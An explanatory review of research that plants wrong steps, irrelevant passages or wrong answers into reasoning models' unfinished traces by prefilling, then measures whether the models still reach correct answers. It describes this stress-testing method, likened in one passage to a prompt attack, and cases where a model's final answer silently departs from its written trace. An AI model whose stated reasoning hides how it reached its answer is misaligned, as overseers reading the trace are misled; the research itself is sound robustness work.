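# Whether reasoning models detect and repair errors planted in their own partial reasoning

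## How is an error planted in a model's reasoning, and what counts as a repair?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a trace, before it answers a question. Traces often contain checks and changes of direction that begin with a word such as "Wait", and some researchers credit these with much of the success of reasoning models on hard problems. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested how well the checks work by writing an error into a model's unfinished trace, letting the model continue, and seeing whether its final answer was still right. An error added this way is a planted error, and reaching the right answer despite it is recovery.

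Published results range from near-perfect recovery to large drops in performance, partly because experiments differ in how they plant the error and what they count as a success.

### Making a model continue from words it did not write

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and continues it, even in a chat. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for users of a common software library, explains that a chat template turns a conversation into one long sequence, with special markers where the user's message begins, where the model's reply begins and where a message ends. The markers differ between models. If the marker that opens the model's reply is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Reasoning models also have a pair of markers around the trace, and whatever follows the closing marker is the answer.

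Prefilling means supplying the first part of the model's reply. The experimenter puts text after the marker that opens the reply, leaves off the marker that would end it, and runs the model, which continues from there. In an experiment with planted errors, the text has to go in the thinking section, which stays open so that the model can keep reasoning. Prefilling the answer would close the thinking section before the model had generated anything, so no further reasoning could follow.

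Prefilled words appear where the model's own words would, and nothing in the sequence shows who wrote them, so the model could only tell them from its own by their content and style. An experimenter can also put the same error in the user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares the two placements to study whether models correct a user's errors more readily than their own.

### One experiment, step by step

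In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. This mid-sized model was made by distillation, which means training one model on text written by another, in this case the much larger R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes muffins with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each, and the model has to work out how much she makes a day. With no error planted, it correctly writes that Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, has 9 left and earns $18.

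In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) use the most careful procedure for planting an error in a trace like this one. They first chose problems that the models could solve, because a model might get other problems wrong even without the planted error. From a set of olympiad mathematics problems they kept 600 that all nine of their models had answered correctly, and they added 231 science and 326 logic problems chosen in the same way.

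Next they cut each model's own correct trace. They split it into steps at the blank lines and define the position of step i as the share of all characters written by the end of that step:

t(i) = (length of steps 1 to i) / (length of the whole trace)

The researchers cut the reasoning at the steps nearest to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of the way through, and remove everything after the cut. In the egg problem, a cut might come at the step that adds up the eggs Janet uses.

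A different model, one without reasoning training, writes a faulty step where the trace was cut. In the egg example, this could be "3 + 4 = 6". Von Recum and colleagues also try six other changes, including an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph of Wikipedia. Two of the seven, a paraphrase of the trace and a correct step by another model, are meant to keep the reasoning correct, so they give some idea of how much a change of wording alone affects the model. After the change, the thinking section is left open and the original model resumes.

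Because generation is partly random, they draw eight continuations from every altered trace and count how many end in the right answer. A trace can pass with at least one right answer, at least five, or all eight. They mostly report the five-answer threshold, which they call majority robustness. The choice of threshold makes a large difference. If every continuation had an independent 80% chance of being right, about 94% of traces would pass the majority test and only 17% would pass the strictest. So a model can have a near-perfect majority score even when a fair number of its continuations fail.

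Phan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write a short faulty opening for each problem, ending right after the miscalculation, and placed it at the very start of the thinking section. Every model therefore gets the same error at the same point, which makes models easy to compare. The drawbacks are that the opening is in another model's style and that the model under test has not yet done any work of its own that could contradict it.

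Errors written by a machine also need checking. One problem in von Recum and colleagues asks for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The step they print as an example of an error sets 500 plus the original number equal to 12 less than nine times the original. That step is correct, since the answer is 64 and 564 is 12 less than nine times 64. A model that continues from it to the right answer had no error to recover from. One example does not show how common such cases are, but any that remain raise the recovery rate.

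### What can happen to the eggs

The table shows the three main ways a run can end once "3 + 4 = 6" is in the trace. The hidden recovery is a real run by Phan and colleagues, and the other two rows are made-up examples that use the same problem.

| Outcome | What the trace contains | Result at the end of the trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | "3 + 4 = 6", then a statement that this is wrong and the sum is 7 | $18 | $18 |
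| Hidden recovery | "3 + 4 = 6", then 10 eggs left to sell | $20 | $18 |
| Wrong answer | "3 + 4 = 6", then 10 eggs left to sell | $20 | $20 |

In the real run, the trace ends with the statement that Janet makes $20 every day. The answer then works through the problem again from the start, getting 3 + 4 = 7, then 9 eggs, then $18, and does not mention the $20. Phan and colleagues interpret such cases as the model detecting the error without recording it in the trace, but the answer alone is not enough evidence for this.

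They also print real examples of the other two outcomes, from the same model on other problems. In these runs they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking. In a problem about a lemonade stand, the planted error was $3 + $2 = $6. The model wrote that the sum is $5, redid the later steps and got the right answer. In a problem about a girl who receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, the planted error was 5 × 8 = 30. The model concluded that she had started with $70, checked this by adding $70 and $30, got $100 and declared the answer correct. That check could not have failed, because the model had got the $70 by subtracting the same wrong $30 from $100.

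The three rows don't cover every case. A trace might contain "3 + 4 = 6" and then continue with 7 without mentioning the error, which is a recovery but neither an explicit correction nor a hidden one. Someone has to read the trace to distinguish this from an announced correction, because the grading by Phan and colleagues only compares the result at the end of the trace and the final answer with the true answer.

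### Noticing, locating, repairing, recovering

Papers use the term "self-correction" for all of this and for much else. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found it applied to anything from a model revising its own answer unaided to a model revising it with a search engine or a code interpreter. The survey also found that many studies never defined their research question in detail.

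Four things a model can do after an error is planted in its reasoning need separate names. Noticing means registering that something is wrong. Locating means identifying "3 + 4 = 6" as the faulty step. Repairing means changing the 6 to 7 and redoing the steps that depend on it. Recovering means reaching the correct final answer, $18.

A single run can show some of these without the others. In one variant of the egg experiment, Phan and colleagues added a single "Wait" to the trace. The model then wrote that something did not seem right, redid the sum with the same 6 eggs, and confirmed $20. Its final answer was $18. The model expressed doubt, prompted by the experimenters' word, and recovered in its final answer, but it did not locate or repair the error in the trace.

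Recovery is by far the easiest of the four to measure, since it only requires comparing two numbers, and most studies report it. It is also weak evidence for the other three, because a model can reach $18 by solving the problem from scratch. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the same material in two tests. The researchers show a model a passage of reasoning and ask whether it helps answer the question, and they separately inject the passage into the model's own thinking section and measure accuracy.

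### Why plant errors at all?

A natural error is one that a model makes itself in ordinary generation. Natural errors are difficult to study directly, even though they are the ones that matter to users, because it is hard to find enough that the model goes on to repair. Phan and colleagues report that when their models answered correctly, the trace was usually correct throughout, and when the answer was wrong, the error usually persisted to the end.

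Someone also has to find the error. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, built BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of 2,186 traces with the first wrong step marked in each. For four of the five tasks, they had at least three people read each of 300 traces step by step. Traces in those tasks averaged only 5 to 12 steps, while reasoning models write far longer traces on harder subjects.

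An experimenter who plants an error knows where it is and what should be there instead, and can repeat the same error across thousands of runs. But the planted error may not resemble one the model would have made itself.

### Earlier experiments, 2023

The technique is older than reasoning models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used planted mistakes to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning at all. They prompted a chat model to reason in a few sentences, replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model write the rest and checked whether the answer changed. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked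 4.67%.

How often the planted mistake changed the answer varied a lot by task. On a scale where 0 means never, algebra problems scored 0.52 and easy science questions 0.07. Lanham and colleagues treated an unchanged answer as a warning sign, since it suggested that the model was ignoring its own reasoning. Later work on robustness counts it as a success. Both readings can be right, and it is impossible to tell from the final answer alone which one applies.

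Other researchers at the time asked models to review finished answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer, criticise its answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. It rose to 97.5% only when the researchers used the answer key to stop the model as soon as its answer was right, and they traced the gains in some earlier papers to this same use of the answer key.

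Tyen and colleagues tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. Asked to locate the first mistake in a trace, the best model, GPT-4, was right 52.87% of the time. They then gave Google's PaLM 2 the location of mistakes in its own traces, and the model replaced the wrong step and continued from there. Depending on the task, this corrected between 18% and 44% of wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was random. The models of 2023 could often fix an error once someone had pointed to it, but they mostly failed to find it themselves. This set-up made repair easier because the bad step was removed before the model continued, whereas a planted error stays in view and keeps influencing later steps.

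Reasoning models are much better at locating errors. Von Recum and colleagues ran the same collection on newer models, and OpenAI's o3 scored between 64.3% and 92.0% on the five tasks, compared with 17.1% to 62.3% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figures match its results when it judged a whole trace at once. It had done better on some tasks when it judged one step at a time (67.67% instead of 40.67% on logical deduction), so the true gap is somewhat smaller. Not every reasoning model shows the gain, since a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 scored only 25.0% on logical deduction.

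### Which models outsiders can test

o3 appears in that comparison because locating an error in someone else's trace takes nothing more than an ordinary question. It does not appear among the nine models into whose traces von Recum and colleagues planted errors. All nine are open-weight, meaning that their developers have published the parameters, so that anyone can run them and control every token of the sequence.

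Most closed models do not allow this. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see only a summary of the reasoning of models such as o3, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models expose the raw trace. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form. Its *Preserved thinking* says that the newest Claude models also reject a request if anything before an earlier block of reasoning has changed, a measure meant to stop rivals from training their own models on Claude's reasoning. Prefilling Claude's visible answer does not get around these restrictions. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response* ruled it out for older models whenever extended thinking was on, and *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), from the software company Agno, says that Claude 4.6 and later do not support it at all.

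Nearly all the evidence on planted errors therefore concerns open-weight models, often small ones. Von Recum and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, Phan and colleagues tested models with 4 to 32 billion, and the largest model Yang and colleagues tested has 70 billion. For the most part, only the developers of the strongest closed models can run the experiment on them.

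## Can a model recover from a long stretch of misleading reasoning?

Reasoning models recover much less reliably from a long planted passage than from a single wrong sum like the one in the egg problem. The passage might be several paragraphs about a different question, or an entire solution that ends in a wrong answer. Some of the strongest models tested do worse on these passages than much smaller models.

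### Four kinds of misleading passage

Yang and colleagues paired 2,064 questions with four kinds of passage, which they call unhelpful thoughts. The questions came from five collections: 30 problems from AIME 2024 (a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students), 500 other competition problems from MATH-500, 1,172 school science questions from ARC Challenge, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and 164 programming tasks from HumanEval.

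The 15 uninformative passages were written by hand from filler phrases that reasoning models often use, such as "Hmm, let me think". They sound like reasoning and end by announcing an answer without giving one. The irrelevant passages are traces that distilled versions of R1 wrote for these same questions, each paired with a question other than the one it was written for.

The researchers made the misdirecting passages by having OpenAI's o4-mini change each question slightly so that its answer changed, then having the distilled models solve the changed question. They checked 50 of the changed questions, and in all of them both the question and the answer differed from the original. For the incorrect passages, they had the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, attempt each original question five times at a setting that makes output more random, and kept one trace that reached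 a wrong answer. The model answered 824 questions correctly all five times, which left 1,240 for this part of the study.

One of the questions is to find p(8), where p is a polynomial of degree 5 and p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for n = 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The answer is 3/56.

| Kind of passage | Example for this question | How a reader could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Filler phrases, then an announcement of an answer that never appears | It has no content about any question |
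| Irrelevant | A trace about photosynthesis that ends with "sugar" | The topic is different |
| Misdirecting | A trace that finds p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3 and gets 1/15 | The numbers in the question are different |
| Incorrect | A trace that tries to find p(8) and gets 1/9 | The mathematics is wrong |

The misdirecting trace correctly solves the changed question, whose answer is 1/15, so rechecking its algebra would reveal no errors.

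Yang and colleagues also cut the irrelevant and misdirecting passages to 10%, 33% and 66% of their length. They tested five distilled versions of R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For some experiments they added two other model families with up to 32 billion parameters: s1.1, which learned to reason by fine-tuning on written traces, and EXAONE Deep, which LG trained with reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results, here mostly correct answers).

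### Judging a passage and recovering from it

When the researchers had a model judge an irrelevant or misdirecting passage, they asked it whether the reasoning had solved the given question or a different one. For an incorrect passage, they asked whether the reasoning had solved the question correctly. They also told the model not to solve the question itself. Models often did so anyway, so the researchers prefilled the start of the trace with an opening about judging the passage.

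Large models were almost perfect at spotting irrelevant passages. They were less accurate on misdirecting passages and very poor on incorrect ones. They could solve many more of those questions from scratch than they could judge correctly, so they might have done better by working out their own answers and comparing, but the instruction ruled this out. They were also much better at accepting correct passages than at rejecting incorrect ones, which suggests that they tend to approve anything on the right topic.

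In the recovery test, the same passages were planted in the model's own trace. Without a planted passage, every distilled model averaged above 70% accuracy. Every kind of passage lowered accuracy, and the largest losses came from irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, a drop that would take a model from 80% of questions right to about 6%.

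Yang and colleagues conclude that the ability to identify a bad passage does not carry over to recovering from it. Their evidence is good for irrelevant passages, which the same models scored near the top at identifying and near the bottom at recovering from. It doesn't support the conclusion for incorrect passages, because the models did badly at both tests, and a model that cannot tell that a solution is wrong has no reason to abandon it. The tests also differ in more than the position of the passage, since the model is asked whether the reasoning is about the right question in the judging test but has to raise the matter itself in the recovery test.

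### Re-checking within the wrong question

Yang and colleagues read 30 successful and 30 failed traces that the 70-billion-parameter model produced after an irrelevant passage cut to 10% of its original length.

In only 16 of the 30 successes did the trace show that the model had noticed it was working on the wrong question. In one of these, it wrote that the original question had been about number theory, not geometry. In another 9, the model returned to the original question only after the thinking section had closed, and then worked out the right answer. These resemble the hidden recovery in the egg problem. The other 5 were right by chance, for example on multiple-choice questions.

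In 28 of the 30 failures, the model carried on with the irrelevant passage. In the other two, it returned to the given question but made a mistake. The model re-evaluated its reasoning at least once in 29 of the 30, but it only checked steps within the line of thought it was following, never whether that line of thought belonged to the question. Counting words such as "Wait" is therefore a poor way to predict whether a model will recover. Sixty traces from one model are a small sample, but the pattern is very lopsided.

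The researchers then tried two ways to encourage re-checking. The first added an instruction to the question, telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain mistakes and that it should try to spot them. This changed accuracy by between −0.05 and +0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second ended the planted passage with "But wait, let me think again", which raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages, and by 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Even with this help, accuracy after incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages was at most about half the baseline.

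The phrase probably helps most there because these passages end with a final answer, after which the model would normally stop thinking. Full irrelevant passages also end with an answer, but the gain for them was small, probably because rechecking the reasoning about an unrelated question does not lead the model back to the original one.

Larger models were better at judging most passages but worse at recovering from short irrelevant ones. Among the distilled versions of R1, the smallest model's accuracy after these short passages was 1.3 times that of the largest. The same pattern appeared in s1.1 and EXAONE Deep and across the five question sets, and neither cue removed it. Larger models were more likely to follow the planted text's line of reasoning. The larger models' disadvantage shrank as the passages got longer, and models of all sizes did about equally badly with full-length passages.

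### Passages that already contain an answer

A weak model wrote all of the incorrect passages in this study, including their final answers. In the polynomial example, the passage ends with the claim that the calculation can be trusted, and then 1/9 as the final answer. A trace normally stops there. The experiment therefore tests whether a model will reopen a finished solution, which is a harder and less common situation than having a mistake in unfinished work.

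A wrong answer seems to mislead models strongly even when the rest of the planted reasoning is correct. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, took correct write-ups of competition problems, removed the sentences that stated the final answer outright, and placed the rest at the start of the thinking section, followed by the word "Alternatively". In a second version, they also changed the correct answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared, and left the other reasoning the same. A distilled version of R1 with 7 billion parameters solved 94.8% of the problems when given the correct number and 28.5% when given the wrong one. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the damage, because the correct version practically gave the answer away.

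Wrong openings that stop before a conclusion reduce accuracy less. For a second experiment, Liao and colleagues collected openings in which the 7-billion-parameter model had led itself astray, and kept only those from which neither it nor a 14-billion-parameter model recovered. The openings averaged 1,355 tokens. Most of the eight models tested lost 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points compared with starting afresh, and the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. The test had only 53 questions, so these losses amount to about two to six questions per model. The questions were also hard enough that the best model solved only 47.2% of them, which left less room for accuracy to fall.

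Two of the eight, Skywork-OR1-32B and Light-R1-32B-DS, are further-trained versions of the same distilled 32-billion-parameter model. Both solved clearly more questions than that model when they started from scratch, but lost over 9 points when given a wrong opening, while the original lost 3.7. This fits the idea that stronger models can be more fragile, though the difference is only about three questions.

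Other researchers made models continue from the openings of their own wrong answers. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME problems dropped by nearly 20 points when models continued from the first 15% of a wrong answer, measured on ten questions per model. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, also used the first 15% and found drops of up to 27.5%. Adding "wait" and "however" after the bad openings recovered at most 9.2%. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter model continue from the first 0 to 1,600 tokens of its wrong answers and found that accuracy fell as the opening grew.

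An opening taken from a wrong answer may be an unpromising start without containing an error, since the mistake may have come later. Still, these experiments cover on-topic reasoning that goes wrong, which is closer to ordinary use than a passage about photosynthesis, and their losses are well below the worst that Yang and colleagues found.

### A change of question partway through

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, asked whether several models could work together on one reasoning trace. Each model would have to handle text it didn't write, so they tested what happens when such text leads a model away from the question.

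The researchers start with a question the model can solve and cut its correct trace at the end of a sentence, 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through. On a new line they add "Wait. Let me think", followed by the first fifth of a trace the same model wrote for a different question. The model continues from there. If it simply finishes the inserted reasoning, it answers the wrong question. Unlike the passages in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the inserted text can come after much of the model's own correct work.

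Li and Goyal tested 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their main comparison uses mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts. On average, the models recovered 74.9% of the time.

The table gives results for eight of the models. All figures are percentages. The benchmark score is a model's average over five sets of math problems, with nothing inserted into its reasoning.

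| Model | Benchmark score | Recovery, average of all positions | Recovery, text inserted at the very start | Average recovery with the opening paragraph kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 44.0 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 96.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 | 56.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 93.4 |
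| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 32.5 | 83.5 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 | 57.1 |

Benchmark score alone does not predict how often a model recovers. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two is about −0.2, which is weak for so few models. At the extremes, AM-Thinking-32B had the highest benchmark score but recovered only a third of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, about one-twentieth of its size, recovered almost always. Recovery falls with size from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, but the distilled versions of R1 show no such trend.

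Models recovered less often on programming tasks, averaging 59.1%. The three models with the best programming scores recovered between 40.7% and 47.9% of the time, while three of the four weakest recovered more than 65% of the time.

Recovery rates barely changed when Li and Goyal took the distracting text from five other models instead of the model being tested. AM-Thinking-32B recovered 33.9% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 97.5%. Doubling the length of the inserted text had mixed effects. This comparison used a separate set of problems chosen for each model. Across the four positions tested at both lengths, recovery fell from about 36% to 22% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and stayed at about 72% for Qwen3-1.7B.

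In the opposite case, when given correct reasoning by a stronger model, no model could solve more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that all the models tested had previously failed to solve.

### Losing track of the question

Models recovered least often when text was inserted at the start of their reasoning. Averaged over the 15 models, recovery was about 56% at that position and 77% when the model had first written a fifth of its own trace. Models usually begin by restating the question, and Li and Goyal suspected that later reasoning depends on this restatement, which the model has not yet written when text is inserted at the start.

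They therefore repeated the test with the first paragraph of the model's own trace left in place. Average recovery at the start position rose from about 56% to 85%. Across all positions, 12 of the 15 models now reached 83.5% or more. QwQ-32B stayed at 79.0%, and LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B improved greatly but remained below 60%.

The restatement cannot explain all of these results. Several models also improved at later positions, where the trace should already have contained their own opening. At the 80% position, 11 of the 15 models got worse, and one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 95.5% to 66.0%. The evidence for the restatement is strongest at the start position, where the obvious difference is whether it is present.

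Restating the question adds no information, because the question is still in the user's message, so the problem must be that the model makes too little use of it. Two studies of ordinary traces, with nothing misleading inserted, found something similar. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compares correct and wrong traces for the same questions, measuring how strongly each step depends on earlier text. In correct traces, the early layers of the network showed a visible dependence on the question. In wrong traces that dependence was much weaker, and the model relied mostly on what it had just written. This is a correlation, so the weaker dependence could be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

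In *RecaLLM* (2026), models solved a mathematics problem and then copied a value from a dictionary in the prompt. They copied less accurately after reasoning than when they only had to look up the value. This was true even when they had solved the problem correctly and the experimenters had written the lookup for them up to the point of copying.

Losing track of the question is a different failure from missing a wrong step. A passage about another question may contain no false statements, so a model could check every line and still reach a wrong answer unless it compared the passage with the question it was asked. Conversely, a model that stays on the question about Janet's ducks can still accept that 3 + 4 = 6. Low recovery from irrelevant text is therefore weak evidence about whether models can find mistakes in their own mathematics. In Yang and colleagues' study, only the incorrect passages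 test that directly, and their drawback is that they already include a finished answer.

It is also unclear how often a model would lose the question this way by itself. Von Recum and colleagues found near-perfect recovery in most cases when they changed a single step. They object that Yang and colleagues' set-up resembles an attack through the prompt, because the planted text is unrelated to the model's own trace. Li and Goyal's test partly addresses this objection by starting with the model's own work, though the sudden switch to another question is still artificial. In the closest real cases, outside text enters the reasoning, such as search results, a program's output or another model's work.

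### How training changes recovery

The 15 models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show why some recover and others don't. So Li and Goyal trained their own small models, changing one thing at a time.

Li and Goyal first varied the teacher, the model whose traces a smaller model learns from in distillation. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correctly answered traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The trained models had similar scores on ordinary problems, but after the first 300 training steps, those taught by AM-Thinking-32B recovered significantly less often, as did their teacher. A 7-billion-parameter version showed the same gap throughout training. Wrong answers can't have passed on this weakness, since the training traces contained none, and Li and Goyal think the style of reasoning did.

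Li and Goyal also tested whether the amount of training data affects recovery, because LIMO-32B had recovered least often. Its developers had trained it on only 817 carefully chosen examples, on the theory that a few excellent examples can teach a model to reason. Li and Goyal trained 3-billion-parameter models on about 600 or 800 such examples and other models on 8,000 or more. Training on the small sets made recovery erratic rather than consistently poor. Versions saved at different points in training could have nearly the same benchmark score but very different recovery, so a developer choosing between them by benchmark score alone would miss the difference.

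Reinforcement learning greatly improved recovery. Li and Goyal took the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models distilled from AM-Thinking-32B, once further distillation no longer helped, and trained them with rewards for correct answers. Recovery improved by 15.3% to 28.9%, while ordinary benchmark scores improved by 5.4% to 7.6%, and the models caught up with those that had better teachers. Li and Goyal suggest this is because distillation shows a model only successful reasoning, while in reinforcement learning the model also produces failed attempts and earns a reward when it gets back on track. They did not test this explanation.

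Two of the 15 models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B, are versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with added reinforcement learning. They recovered 82.4% and 88.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the original. But AM-Thinking-32B also had reinforcement learning after distillation, so this kind of training does not guarantee a high recovery rate.

Recovery may also depend on the kind of misleading text. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, gave R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of medium difficulty, which raised its average benchmark score from 40.6% to 44.0%. When models had to continue from the first 30% of their own wrong answers, the newly trained model lost 16.9 points and the original lost 12.0. Here the misleading text was about the right question, so the model had to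 doubt its own work rather than remember the question. Reinforcement learning could well improve one of these abilities without the other.

Kim and colleagues got better results by starting the training from wrong openings. They chose openings from which the model still reached the right answer about half the time, and rewarded it when it did. The trained model lost only 6.5 points in the same test, and its benchmark average was 44.5%. The training also made it somewhat less likely to follow good reasoning. It gained 12.1 points when given the first 30% of a correct answer, compared with 20.0 for the original model.

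## Can a model recover from a single wrong step or false result?

Most reasoning models recover from one wrong step almost every time, at least on problems they can already solve. In an early experiment, however, models tended to adopt a false result and ignore the correct steps before it. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, changed digits in the final result of correct reasoning and left the earlier steps intact. In the egg problem, this would be like correctly working out that Janet sells 9 eggs at $2 each, then writing that she makes $19.

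But Cui and colleagues put the altered reasoning in the user's message, introduced as the model's "previous thought". The model read it as part of the prompt and then started a new trace, so it never had to continue from the error. The experiment shows how far models trust reasoning they are given, not whether they catch an error partway through their own. It is also narrow, since the tasks were plain arithmetic apart from six word problems. The models caught the change more easily when the researchers altered more digits, so a false result may be most misleading when it is nearly right.

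### One changed step in a model's own trace

Von Recum and colleagues planted errors in the thinking section, partway through correct traces written by the model being tested. They tested nine models with seven kinds of change at five cut points, and sampled eight continuations from each altered trace, for a total of about 2.9 million.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote five of the seven changes: a correct next step, a wrong next step, an invented mathematical fact, a one-sentence opening on an unrelated topic (such as bias in machine learning), and a paraphrase of everything up to the cut. The other two, made without a model, either replaced the last step with a Wikipedia paragraph or scattered random characters through that step until they made up a third of its length.

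Most models scored close to 100% on majority robustness (at least five of eight continuations correct) for most changes. The detailed results also give an average for each model, change and cut point. Judging by their standard deviations, these averages are the percentage of individual continuations that were correct, so they do not depend on the five-of-eight threshold. The table shows these percentages for the maths problems, averaged over the five cut points.

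| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | Invented fact | Unrelated opening | Wikipedia paragraph | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 90.7 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 84.7 | 77.9 | 86.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98.2 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 94.3 | 92.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 96.9 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 87.5 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 90.9 | 97.2 | 89.1 |
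| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 98.7 | 90.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 92.7 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 89.6 | 91.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 67.6 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 90.9 | 81.0 | 99.1 |

A model that solved a problem once can still fail it on another try. None of the seven changes just cuts the reasoning off and lets the model resume, so the correct step is the best available baseline for how often a model would have failed anyway.

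Compared with a correct step, a wrong step did almost no harm in maths. The smallest model lost 3.1 points and the other eight lost at most 0.6, with two of them doing slightly better after a wrong step. Accuracy was lower on the science problems, but a wrong step again made little difference. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right in 91.5% of its science continuations after a wrong step and 91.4% after a correct one.

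Model size mattered more on the logic problems, which include keeping track of seven objects as people swap them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 63.6% of the time after a wrong step and 74.4% after a correct one, a loss of 10.8 points. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost 1 to 2 points, and larger ones lost less than 1. The smallest model may have lost more accuracy here than in maths because each position in a task like the swapping one depends on earlier positions, so an error carries forward unless the model corrects it.

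Von Recum and colleagues report that early changes do more damage than late ones, but for wrong steps, most of this difference also appears when the step is correct. After a wrong step, the smallest model's success in maths rose from 81.6% at the earliest cut to 93.3% at the latest. After a correct step, it rose from 85.1% to 96.2%, and the gap stayed at about 3 points throughout. A model that resumes near the end of its trace has less left to get wrong, and may already have written down the answer.

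### Several wrong steps, and a change of model

A single wrong step leaves plenty of correct reasoning around it. To test the effect of multiple errors, the researchers planted up to five wrong steps in the logic traces, starting 30% of the way through, and let the model write one paragraph of its own between one error and the next.

| Model | Accuracy after one wrong step (%) | Accuracy after five (%) |
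|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 45.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 84.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0 | 88.1 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 96.8 | 91.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9 | 94.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.1 |

The two strongest models were barely affected. The distilled models declined only slightly in absolute terms, but the 14-billion-parameter one's failure rate roughly quadrupled, from 1.6% to 6.6%. There was no matching test with five correct steps written by another model, so some of the decline may come from the repeated interruptions rather than the errors.

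In another test, one model wrote the trace up to the same point and a different model continued it after the change. QwQ-32B reached a majority robustness of 99.3% on its own traces and 97.1% on those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model reached 65.3% on its own traces and 67.1% on QwQ-32B's. Recovery therefore depended almost entirely on which model continued the trace.

### What recovery costs

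A model that reaches the right answer after a wrong step may need considerably more reasoning to get there. After a wrong step, traces were 9% to 32% longer than the originals in eight of the nine models, not counting the planted text. Part of this increase comes from the interruption itself, since even a correct step written by another model lengthened most traces slightly. After subtracting that effect, the wrong step accounts for 3 to 18 percentage points of the increase.

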